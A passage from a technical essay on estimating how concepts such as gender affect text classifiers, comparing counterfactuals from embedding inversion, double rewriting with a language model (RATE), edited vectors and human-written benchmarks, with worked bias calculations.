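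In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) define the same error for texts that a large language model has rewritten. They tested a reward model, which scores text quality, on film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began. The first letter should have almost no effect on the score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the naive estimate attributes a two-point loss to the vowel when the typos caused it. The false effect grew as they added more typos. It disappeared when they compared the rewrite with a second rewrite that restored the vowel, because both texts then had correct spelling.

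With an inverter, we can compare the decoded counterfactual with the reconstruction. Let $b_0 = m(r) - m(s)$ be the error without an edit, here −0.05. Then

$$m(s') - m(r) = \tau + b_1 - b_0$$

which gives −0.12. This corrected estimate is closer to the truth because most of the −0.07 also occurs without an edit.

The subtraction helps only if $b_0$ has the same sign as $b_1$ and is less than twice as large as $b_1$. Inversion tends to replace unusual details with common ones, which could make a reconstruction look *more* like a typical physician's biography. If the reconstruction scored 0.84, the corrected estimate would be −0.21, which is worse than the naive one.

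Averaging over many biographies removes random errors but leaves the average of $b_1 - b_0$. If the differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval from 7,578 biographies extends only about 0.005 on each side of the estimate. A naive estimate of −0.17 would look very precise, but its interval would exclude the true effect.

The bias also depends on the classifier, which matters when comparing several models on the same counterfactual texts, as Gat and colleagues do. Suppose gender has a true effect of −0.05 on each of two classifiers, and the inverter often garbles hospital names. If the garbling adds −0.10 to the estimate for a classifier that relies on those names and −0.01 for one that doesn't, the naive estimates are −0.15 and −0.06. The first classifier would seem far more gender-biased than the second, although they differ only in how they respond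 to hospital names.

### Why the edit changes the error

To see what the subtraction can remove, we can split $b_1$ by adding a fifth text, which the inverter decodes from the embedding of the true counterfactual:

$$b_1 = \big[m(D(\mathrm{enc}(s^*))) - m(s^*)\big] + \big[m(s') - m(D(\mathrm{enc}(s^*)))\big]$$

The first bracket is ordinary inversion error, which should be close to $b_0$ because *s\** is an ordinary biography. The second bracket arises only because the edited vector differs from the embedding of *s\**, and a reconstruction provides no information about it. If the fifth text scores 0.66, the brackets are −0.04 and −0.03. Subtracting $b_0$ removes the −0.04 and slightly more, leaving an error of −0.02.

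The second bracket may be large in practice. Saillenfest got a BLEU score of 79 when decoding the embeddings of true counterfactuals, and 61 or less when decoding edited embeddings. Some of that drop comes from pronouns that didn't flip, and BLEU doesn't measure how a classifier would respond, but the edit clearly made decoding less accurate.

A likely reason is that the inverter was trained only on embeddings of real texts. In their paper on noisy embeddings, Wang and colleagues describe these embeddings as lying on a manifold, a surface within the much larger space of possible vectors. Noise moves a vector off this surface, into a region the inverter was not trained on. An edit probably moves a sentence embedding off it too, much as steering does to hidden states in the proof by Mishra and colleagues.

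The noise experiments give a rough idea of how large an embedding error makes decoding unreliable. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which nearly disabled vec2text in the test by Morris and colleagues, moves a 768-dimensional vector by about 0.28. Anyone with rule-generated counterfactuals can measure the distance from each edited GTR-base embedding to the embedding of its true counterfactual. If it is close to 0.28, $b_0$ is probably a poor guide to $b_1$. This is not a strict threshold, because noise points in random directions, while the errors from an edit may all point in the same direction.

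Even for real texts, $b_0$ depends on which texts the inverter reconstructs. When Seputis and colleagues tested one of the released inverters, its BLEU score was 95 on questions of about 16 tokens and 8 on news texts of 128 tokens. The reconstructions should therefore come from the same biographies as the counterfactuals. Even then, they can't show details that the inverter adds only after writing "she".

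Reber and colleagues prove that comparing two rewritten texts gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. For inversion, the first assumption is that the inverter makes the same kinds of mistakes with and without the edit. The second is that a given mistake changes the score by the same amount whether the text describes a man or a woman.

Probabilities easily violate the assumption about the score because, for many classifiers, the same loss of evidence lowers a probability of 0.70 more than one of 0.80. We can reduce this problem by converting each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), before subtracting. In the example, the true effect is then −0.54, the corrected estimate −0.57 and the naive estimate −0.85. The corrected estimate is off by about 5%, compared with 20% when we subtract probabilities. However, an average change in log-odds is a different quantity from an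 average change in probability, so researchers should choose the scale before looking at the results.

### Failed flips

A decoded text that still describes a man can't show the effect of describing a woman. The definition of $b_1$ includes such failures, but it helps to separate them. Let *p* now be the share of texts that flip, and let $e_1$ be the average error from everything else that is wrong with the edited texts. If this error and the true effect are the same for texts that flip and texts that don't, the corrected estimate averages

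$$p\,\tau + (e_1 - b_0)$$

Failed flips pull the estimate towards zero. At the 82% to 86% flip rates that readers found for MiMiC, a true effect of −0.10 would appear as about −0.08 or −0.09, even with a perfect inverter. A text that mixes "he" and "her" may count as partly flipped, depending on how much each word affects the classifier's output.

The other errors can hide this loss. Suppose the scores in the example are averages for texts that flip, but only 80% of all texts do. The formula gives −0.08 − 0.02 = −0.10, which is exactly right even though the edit and the decoding are both faulty. Improving the edit until every text flips would change the estimate to −0.12, while removing only the remaining decoding error would change it to −0.08. Either improvement alone makes the estimate worse, so agreement with a known effect isn't enough to show that a pipeline works. Dividing the estimate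 by the flip rate doesn't solve the problem, because it also enlarges the decoding error and gives −0.125.

Goyal and colleagues found a loss of this kind with images, where they knew the true effects. They trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on data in which the bars' colour was correlated with their direction. They then estimated the effect of colour in two ways, using a variational autoencoder that takes the desired colour as an input. The first method compares an original image with a version decoded in the other colour. The second compares two decoded images that share a random latent vector but differ in the colour input.

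| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Original and decoded image | Two decoded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Comparing two decoded texts may not work just as well, because the two methods also differ in where the latent vector comes from. A vector encoded from a red bar may still contain information about its colour, and the decoder may then draw another red bar despite the new input. If so, failed flips caused the low estimates, and subtracting a reconstruction would not have fixed them. The paper doesn't explain the gap. On coloured digits, both methods came within 0.005 of the true effect, so the problem doesn't arise everywhere.

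### Which changes count as error

The discussion so far assumes that the true counterfactual is known. But Avitan and colleagues noticed that male doctors often lose the title "Dr." when the edit makes them women. In one of their random samples, the reconstruction describes Dr. Russ Meka, who has a Ph.D. in Global Affairs from the University of Michigan. After a MiMiC+ edit, the decoded text describes Ms. Meka, who still has a Ph.D. in the same subject, but from Rutgers. The new university is probably an error, but the new title could be part of how the encoder represents gender.

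Whether a change to the title "Dr." counts as a decoding error depends on what we want to estimate. Goyal and colleagues define the concept effect relative to the process that generates the data, and different processes give different effects. If someone changes only the words that mark gender in a biography, "Dr." stays. But if we ask how the biography would have read had its subject been a woman, the title might have changed too, because people may use "Dr." less often for women who hold doctorates.

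Suppose the true counterfactual in the example scores 0.70 with "Dr." and 0.65 with "Ms.". The two estimates then have these errors:

| Quantity | True value | Error of the naive estimate (−0.17) | Error of the corrected estimate (−0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of gender with the title held fixed | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Effect of gender including the change of title | −0.15 | −0.02 | +0.03 |

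The corrected estimate is better for the effect with the title held fixed, but the naive estimate happens to be better for the effect that includes it. We therefore have to choose which effect we are estimating before we can call a change contamination or say which estimate is more accurate.

Gat and colleagues make this choice explicit by requiring a causal graph before any estimation. The graph shows which concepts affect the text and how they affect one another. *CausaLM* (2020), which estimates the effects of concepts on text classifiers, gives the example of texts about politicians. The politician and the adjectives in a text may vary together because a hidden factor influences both. Estimating the effect of the adjectives therefore requires changing them while keeping the politician the same.

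Even if we want to include the consequences of gender, the edit may also change things that aren't consequences of it. "Ms." might become more likely because people drop women's doctoral titles, or only because more of the women in the data are nurses, who rarely have such titles.

Changes of occupation need particular care when the classifier predicts occupations. In the Fayetteville sample, the edit turned a doctor into a nurse. A classifier that gives "physician" a lower score after such an edit is responding correctly to the text, and counting the drop as an effect of gender would make it look biased. An audit of such a classifier for unequal treatment should therefore hold the occupation fixed.

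The analyst also chooses whose biographies to change. Reber and colleagues point out that the average effect for texts that have an attribute can differ substantially from the effect for those that lack it. Changing men's biographies into women's can therefore give a different answer from the reverse, even without decoding errors. The errors may also differ by direction, since readers found the texts less readable after female-to-male edits than after male-to-female ones.

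The change from "Dr." to "Ms." is a finding for someone who only wants to know what the encoder associates with gender, provided that the inverter didn't add it. But a classifier given that text responds to everything the edit changed, so reporting its response as the effect of gender alone would be misleading.

### When the encoder and the classifier are different models

Avitan and colleagues edited the embeddings of GTR-base but built their occupation classifiers on another model, roberta-base. Their decoded texts reflect GTR-base's associations with gender, which roberta-base may not share. Suppose a classifier responds to "Dr." but not to pronouns, names or "Ms.". If editing the GTR-base embedding removes "Dr." from the decoded text, the classifier's score for "physician" falls, and the estimate shows an effect of gender even though the classifier doesn't respond to gendered words.

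GTR-base's associations contaminate the estimate for someone who wants to explain the classifier with everything but gender held fixed. A perfect inverter would not remove these associations, because it would reproduce them more faithfully. Editing the classifier's own encoder would at least show associations that the classifier could use, but whether they count as error would still depend on the quantity being estimated.

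A classifier that takes the edited embedding as input needs no decoded text, so inversion error does not arise. Lemberger and Saillenfest give such classifiers edited vectors directly. They check the results against genuine counterfactuals from a synthetic dataset, in which they can change one concept in the text itself.

### Evidence from training on decoded texts

Avitan and colleagues trained occupation classifiers on several sets of biographies. Their results give some idea of how much inversion error affects a classifier, but they don't estimate a concept effect, because the experiment changes the classifier.

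They measure bias by the gap between women's and men's true positive rates. The true positive rate for an occupation is the share of people in it whom the classifier labels correctly. With $\mathrm{gap}_k$ for the difference between the genders in occupation *k*, the overall gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{gap}_k^2}$$

for *K* = 28 occupations. All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

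| Training texts | Accuracy | F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.42 | 79.63 | 14.27 |
| Reconstructions only | 81.52 | 72.08 | 13.69 |
| Originals without gender words | 85.33 | 77.75 | 11.22 |
| Originals and LEACE counterfactuals | 86.59 | 81.80 | 12.95 |
| Originals and MiMiC counterfactuals | 86.12 | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ counterfactuals | 85.76 | 80.31 | 10.59 |

Training on reconstructions alone lowered accuracy by almost five points, so $b_0$ is unlikely to be negligible for every biography. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by more than seven points. If Avitan and colleagues gave each occupation equal weight when averaging F1, as its lower values suggest, inversion does more damage in rare occupations. The bias in a concept-effect estimate may then vary by occupation.

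The size of the drop in accuracy is somewhat doubtful. Avitan and colleagues give 14,560 as both the number of training biographies and the number of short biographies in the development set, a held-out part of the data. They tested the classifiers on all 39,369 biographies in that set. If both statements are right, more than a third of the test biographies were also in the training data, which would favour every classifier trained on originals. The repeated number may be a slip, because a dataset of almost 400,000 biographies should contain far more than 14,560 short ones.

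Adding MiMiC+ counterfactuals to the originals reduced the gap from 14.27 to 10.59. The table does not show how much of this reduction is due to the edit, because it has no classifier trained on originals and unedited reconstructions. Such a classifier would have had just as many texts, with the inverter's usual errors but no change of gender. Comparing it with the MiMiC+ classifier would isolate the edit's contribution, much as subtracting $m(r)$ does for a single biography.

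Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of the improvement comes from the additional, reworded texts. A classifier that trains on two versions of each biography may rely less on any particular word, including pronouns. F1 rose with all three kinds of counterfactual, and rose most with LEACE, which isn't meant to flip gender. This suggests extra decoded text helps the classifier regardless of the edit.

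Some evidence suggests that the edit matters too. The three augmented training sets contain the same number of decoded texts from the same inverter, yet the gap ranges from 12.95 with LEACE to 10.59 with MiMiC+. The MiMiC+ texts may contain more errors, but errors alone don't seem to close the gap, since the classifier trained only on reconstructions still had a gap of 13.69.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Avitan and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.02 for the gap with MiMiC and 0.0 for every accuracy. If these were percentages, the training runs would vary implausibly little, so they are probably fractions, which would make 0.02 two percentage points. The difference between LEACE and MiMiC would then be well within the variation between runs, but the drop from 14.27 to 10.59 would probably still be real.

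Adding counterfactuals reduced the gap more than deleting gender words only when the counterfactuals were made with MiMiC+, though Avitan and colleagues draw this conclusion about counterfactuals in general. Deleting the words gave a gap of 11.22, smaller than with LEACE or MiMiC, and required no inverter, though F1 was lower.

The missing comparison would be easy to add. Avitan and colleagues already had the reconstructions, so it would take only three more training runs.

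## Correcting and cross-checking the estimate

Subtracting the score of a reconstruction removes the errors that an inverter makes on any vector, but not the extra errors it makes on edited vectors. Removing those requires a comparison text that also comes from an edited vector. Reber and colleagues developed this idea for text rewritten by a language model and called their method RATE. They have the model rewrite each text to change the concept, then rewrite the result to change it back, and they compare the two rewrites.

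### Rewriting twice

Let Re(*s*, *c'*) be the text that a language model returns when asked to give *s* the concept value *c'* and change nothing else. For texts that start with the value *c*, the estimated effect of going from *c* to *c'* is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[m\big(\mathrm{Re}(s_i, c')\big) - m\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(s_i, c'),\, c)\big)\Big]$$

The formula doesn't use the original text's score. RATE does the same in reverse for texts that start with *c'*, and weights the two averages by the number of texts in each group.

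One film review in the experiments begins "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". When asked to make it start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed the first words to "An ex-girlfriend". When asked to undo this, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". Changing "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" is an off-target change that would affect a comparison between the first rewrite and the original. Comparing the two rewrites cancels it out, because both contain it.

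The proof that RATE is unbiased divides a text's properties into the concept *C*, the properties *Z* that rewriting never changes, and the properties ξ that it may change, such as spelling. In these terms, the two assumptions from the last section are:

- **Direction.** After a rewrite, ξ has the same distribution whichever way the rewrite changed the concept.
- **Additivity.** The score is a sum, $m_1(C, Z) + m_2(\xi)$, so a spelling mistake costs the same whatever the value of the concept.

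The average of $m_2$ is then equal for both rewrites and cancels, which leaves $m_1(c', Z) - m_1(c, Z)$, the effect of the concept. The first assumption also requires ξ to have the same distribution after two rewrites as after one. GPT-4o's typo correction satisfies this condition because a corrected text has no typos left, but errors that accumulate with every rewrite would violate it.

Reber and colleagues ran two tests in which they knew roughly what the answer should be. The first was the planted-typo test from the last section, in which single rewriting produced a false effect but RATE didn't. Comparing the average scores of reviews that did and didn't start with a vowel also produced a false effect, which grew with the share of misspelled words.

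The second test estimated how a review's length affects a sentiment classifier, which should respond only to sentiment. Reber and colleagues built eleven sets of reviews in which the share of long texts rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. They report 9,374 reviews per set, but their counts after dropping overlong texts add up to about 9,148. The difference between group averages closely followed the planted correlation. Single rewriting nearly sufficed, with estimates that stayed near zero and drifted only slightly downwards as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimates didn't drift. Single rewriting probably did better than in the first test because this classifier hardly responded to whatever else GPT-4o changed.

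In both tests the true effect is zero, so a method that shrank every estimate towards zero would also pass. A third test partly addresses this by measuring an effect that should be positive, the effect of helpfulness on a reward model's score, in 5,148 answers. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant as Reber and colleagues made helpful answers more or less complex, and it varied less than the estimate from single rewriting. But nobody knows the true effect in this case, so the test can't show whether RATE's stable estimate is accurate.

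### Decoding twice

The same procedure works with an inverter. For a man's biography, the steps are:

1. Encode the biography, apply the male-to-female edit and decode the result. This gives *s'*.
2. Encode *s'* with the same encoder.
3. Apply the female-to-male edit to this new vector and decode it. This gives *s''*.
4. Subtract the classifier's score for *s''* from its score for *s'*, and average over all biographies.

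The mean-difference edit and MiMiC are both invertible, so reversing either one on the vector itself returns the original embedding, which decodes to the ordinary reconstruction. Skipping the second step and reversing the edit this way would therefore give the corrected estimate from the last section.

With the second step included, both texts come from edited vectors, so errors that the edits cause can cancel. In the last section's example, the male doctor's biography scores 0.80 for "physician", the true effect of gender is −0.10, and the decoded counterfactual scores 0.63, which is 0.07 too low. If *s''* also scores 0.07 too low, at 0.73, the estimate is 0.63 − 0.73 = −0.10, which matches the true effect, whereas subtracting the reconstruction's score gave −0.12.

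Reber and colleagues tested RATE only on rewrites by GPT-4o, which can copy names from the original text. An inverter has to regenerate every name from a vector, so it can make new mistakes in each round of decoding, and *s''* goes through two rounds while *s'* goes through one. If the second round lowers the score by another 0.07, *s''* scores 0.66 and the estimate is only −0.03. If each round adds an error *e* and nothing cancels between rounds, the naive estimate averages τ + *e* and the double-decoding estimate averages τ − *e*, so decoding twice would be as inaccurate as making no correction, but in the opposite direction.

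The second round may well do less damage than the first, because the decoded text has already lost many of its unusual names, and common names are easier to recover. Flipping and decoding a third time can test this. The first and third decoded texts both describe women and come from edited vectors. If their average scores match, the errors have probably stopped accumulating, and the comparison of *s'* with *s''* is credible. In the example, the third text would score 0.63 if the errors had stopped accumulating and 0.49 if they had not. If they stop only later, one can compare a later pair of texts instead.

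The assumption about direction is also doubtful for gender. Readers in the study by Avitan and colleagues found that decoded biographies lost readability when the edit turned women into men, but not when it turned men into women. When double decoding starts from a man's biography, the less damaging edit produces *s'* and the more damaging one produces *s''*. If the additional damage lowers the "physician" score of *s''* by 0.03, from 0.73 to 0.70, the estimate shrinks from −0.10 to −0.07.

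Averaging in results that start from women's biographies doesn't remove the error. The more damaging edit then comes first, but it still produces the text about a man, so the male text scores 0.03 too low in both cases. The readers judged readability, not classifier scores, so we can't use their answers to estimate how large this error would be. Someone who has biographies with pronouns swapped by rule can measure it by computing the average error separately for each direction. If the errors have levelled off, double decoding fails to remove the difference between the two directions.

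### Adjusting for failed flips

Failed flips distort the estimate more when decoding twice, because both edits have to work. After MiMiC, readers saw the target gender in 86% of men's biographies and 82% of women's. If decoded texts flip back as often as real ones, and texts that fail to flip stay male throughout, only 71% of the pairs will differ in gender, and a true effect of −0.10 would appear as about −0.07.

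One remedy is to divide by the change in gender that the edit actually achieved. With *q* for the share of texts that show the target gender and a bar for an average over texts, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\overline{m(s')} - \overline{m(r)}}{q(s') - q(r)}$$

where *r* is the reconstruction, or *s''* when decoding twice. Economists use the same ratio for experiments in which some people don't take the treatment offered to them. It is valid only if the edit affects the score through gender alone, since division also enlarges any remaining decoding error.

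How much the decoding error grows when we divide by the achieved change depends on the edit. Saillenfest found that 46% of gender words matched the target after a mean-difference edit, and 92% after the linear approximation of MUtE. If we take these shares as the achieved change, dividing by 0.46 would more than double the error, while dividing by 0.92 would increase it by about 9%. But the MUtE approximation also garbled far more of the text, so its error may be larger before the division.

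The other remedy is to drop the texts that failed to flip. This doesn't enlarge the error, but it changes whose biographies the estimate describes. Suppose we have 1,000 biographies of male doctors. Half of them contain one or two pronouns and little else about gender, and the other half are full of gendered detail:

| Biographies | Number | True effect | Share that flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few signs of gender | 500 | −0.04 | 90% |
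| Many signs of gender | 500 | −0.16 | 60% |

The average true effect is −0.10. Suppose also that the edited texts read slightly more like typical doctors' biographies than the reconstructions do, which adds 0.02 to every difference in score, and that all reconstructions keep the original gender. Of the 1,000 texts, 750 flip, and the possible estimates are:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Keep all texts, no adjustment | −0.046 |
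| Keep all texts, divide by 0.75 | −0.061 |
| Drop the 250 failures | −0.068 |
| Drop the failures, then give each half equal weight | −0.080 |

Without decoding error, dividing and dropping would both give −0.088, the average effect among the texts that flip. This is smaller in magnitude than −0.10 because the biographies with the largest effects are the hardest to flip. The decoding error of 0.020 changes the dropping estimate to −0.068. Dividing enlarges that error to 0.027, so its estimate is −0.061. Averaging within each half before combining them removes the selection bias, so the last estimate is off only by the decoding error of 0.02.

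This reweighting requires knowing which features make a text hard to flip. Counting the pronouns and gendered nouns in the original is a reasonable start. The reweighting also assumes that, among biographies with similar counts, those that flip have the same effects and decoding errors as those that don't. This may be false, because an edit large enough to change every pronoun may also change the subject's profession from medicine to nursing. Dropping the texts that failed to flip would then select those with the worst off-target changes.

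Texts with both "he" and "her" also need a rule, chosen before looking at any scores. I would report the estimates with and without the failures. If they differ a lot, the failures matter too much to trust either adjustment.

### Scoring the edited vector directly

Scoring the edited vector itself avoids inversion error, but *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* shows that other errors remain. Lemberger and Saillenfest represent each text by a BERT vector and divide it into a small part from which a linear classifier could predict the concept, and a remainder $h^\perp$. Their edit keeps the remainder and replaces the small part with the one that a linear regression predicts for a text of the target class:

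$$f(h) = h^\perp + W_{c'}\,h^\perp + b_{c'}$$

Because the new part depends on the remainder, the edit can change a nurse's biography differently from a surgeon's.

They tested it on EEEC+, a synthetic collection of 40,000 two-sentence texts about a person's mood. Each text comes from a template, so replacing the name and pronouns gives an exact counterfactual. For example, Heidi in an "amazing" situation becomes Hugh in the same situation. The classifier predicts the mood. In one version of its training data, mood was unrelated to gender or race. In the other, 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the rest were about women (or about Black Americans, in the experiments on race).

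| Concept | Mood in training data | Average change, true counterfactual | Average change, edited vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Unrelated | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender | Correlated | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race | Unrelated | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race | Correlated | 0.192 | 0.211 |

The rows without a correlation may not indicate a serious failure. The table measures only the size of each change in the predicted probabilities, not its direction, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel. Replacing Heidi with Hugh also swaps one particular name for another, which can shift BERT's vector in ways unrelated to gender. The edited vector leaves out these shifts. Averaging the signed changes would have shown whether the edited vector also missed a real effect of gender.

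For the biased classifiers, the edited vectors overstate the effect by 24% for gender and 10% for race. Lemberger and Saillenfest suspect that a small share of texts with poor counterparts causes this, and they show that the estimates for individual texts track the true effects much better when those texts are removed. But they identify those texts using the true counterfactuals, which someone who needs the method wouldn't have.

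They also applied the edit to CEBaB, the restaurant reviews that crowdworkers edited one aspect at a time. Here the effect is the change in the predicted star rating when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human-edited reviews | Edited vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The edited vectors put the four aspects in the right order. Lemberger and Saillenfest describe the two sets of results as well aligned, but this is less true for service, where the edited vectors overstate the effect by almost half. None of this error comes from decoding. An estimate from decoded text would contain the same kind of error, plus inversion error.

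On *Bias in Bios*, comparing the classifier's predictions before and after the gender flip showed which pairs of occupations it confuses because of gender. For example, of the women's biographies that it correctly labels "surgeon" after the flip, it had labelled 10.8% "physician" before. The edited vectors recovered 8 of the 10 pairs that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found by swapping gender words in the text.

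Someone who wants only an effect estimate, and whose classifier runs on an encoder they can edit, therefore doesn't need to decode. For everyone else, scoring the edited vectors directly can help measure how much decoding contributes to an estimate. A researcher trains a simple occupation classifier on the encoder's embeddings and scores each edited vector, then decodes the vector, re-encodes the text and scores the result. If the estimated effect is −0.10 from the edited vectors and −0.15 from the re-encoded texts, decoding accounts for −0.05. A different classifier may respond differently to the same decoding errors, but a large gap is a reason for caution with any classifier.

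### Rewriting with a language model

The estimate can also be checked by having a language model rewrite the text, which requires neither the edit nor the inverter. Gat and colleagues compared several ways of producing counterfactuals for CEBaB. For each, they estimated how 24 changes to a review would affect five sentiment models, then compared these estimates with reference estimates based on human edits. The error in the table averages three measures: the distance between the estimated and reference effects, their difference in direction, and their difference in size.

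| Source of counterfactuals | Error, one per review | Error, ten per review |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Matching looks for an existing review that has the target value and is otherwise similar, instead of writing a new one. It is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting but much less accurate on this benchmark. T5 leads narrowly, partly because it was trained on edits written for the same benchmark. These results are from 2023, and today's language models should be better at following the instruction to change nothing else.

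Averaging over ten counterfactuals reduced every method's error. An inverter with beam search also produces several candidate texts, so one could average over those, though they may all contain the same mistakes.

Unlike an edit fitted to gender labels, a prompt can also specify which effect to estimate. Gat and colleagues let the consequences of the changed concept vary, unless they want only its direct effect. A prompt that changes the gender in a male doctor's biography can require the same occupation and degrees, and can either fix the title "Dr." or let it change.

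The rewriting model makes errors of its own, so RATE's second rewrite is useful here too. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 reviews twice. They also found that the concept made little sense for some texts. When they had GPT-4o make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A biography that gives no sign of its subject's gender could cause similar problems, so such texts should be excluded from both methods.

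Decoding is unnecessary if the question is only how a classifier responds to gender and a prompt can describe the intended change. Someone who has decoded for another reason, such as studying the encoder, can check the estimate with little extra work by having a language model rewrite a few hundred biographies. A decoded estimate of −0.17 next to a rewriting estimate of −0.10 would suggest that the edit or the inverter changed something else that the classifier responds to. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the decoded estimate is right, because language models and inverters both tend to tidy up text, which could bias both estimates in the same way.

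### Human-written counterfactuals and later benchmarks

The errors in the last table are measured against human edits. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that CEBaB's editors had no access to the process that produced the original reviews. An edited review is one person's guess at what the diner would have written after a different meal, so the reference effects are approximations too. CEBaB also contains only short reviews and four concepts that are related in simple ways.

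Toker and colleagues avoid the guesswork by generating the texts themselves. A set of equations determines each concept's value from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise. A language model then writes a text from these values, a template taken from real text and a description of the author. To produce a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute those that depend on it, and have the model rewrite the text without random sampling. The noise, the template and the author stay the same. Their three datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and predicting workplace violence.

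These counterfactuals are exact by definition, but the definition includes every difference between the two texts. If a changed concept leads the language model to reword an unrelated sentence, the rewording counts as part of the concept's effect. The texts are also synthetic, so Toker and colleagues call the counterfactuals "silver" instead of gold.

LIBERTy also scores methods on whether they put effects in the right order. Suppose changing a candidate's experience affects a model's output more than changing their gender does. Estimates that get this order right can be useful even if both are too large. A decoding pipeline could score well here even with considerable errors, as long as they are smaller than the gaps between the effects.

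Two of the results affect the choice of a cross-check. Matching did best overall on LIBERTy when it used representations from a model fine-tuned on the dataset in question, though every method left much room for improvement. Rewriting's large lead on CEBaB may therefore not carry over to texts in which concepts influence one another. Toker and colleagues also found that some language models, including GPT-4o, responded very little to demographic concepts, possibly because of how their developers trained them. For such a model, decoding error could easily be larger than the true effect, and an uncorrected estimate would show a bias that doesn't exist.

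Neither benchmark can correct an estimate for *Bias in Bios*. For that, one needs counterfactuals of the biographies themselves, but not of all of them. Let $d_i$ be the estimated effect for biography *i* from decoded text, by any of the methods above, and let $t_j$ be the effect from a hand-written counterfactual, for a random sample of *n* biographies. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(d_j - t_j)$$

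The second term measures the average decoding error on the sample and subtracts it from the overall estimate. This corrects for failed flips, errors that depend on direction and errors that interact with gender, so it needs none of RATE's assumptions. It does require that the hand-written texts change exactly what the chosen definition of the effect specifies.

Suppose that decoding gives an estimate of −0.12 for 7,578 biographies. On a random sample of 400, it also gives −0.12, while the hand-written versions give −0.10. The corrected estimate is −0.10. If the individual errors $d_j - t_j$ have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.011 on each side. With the 400 hand-written pairs alone, it would extend about 0.02 on each side if the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, so decoding nearly halves the interval. If the decoding errors varied as much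 as the true effects, decoding would not narrow the interval.

When the effect covers only pronouns and titles, a rule can produce a counterfactual for every biography, so neither decoding nor a human-written sample is necessary. People have to write the sample when the effect should include other changes that go along with gender, or when no rule can swap the concept. Writers may disagree about whether a female doctor's biography should keep the "Dr.", so the instructions have to settle that before they start.
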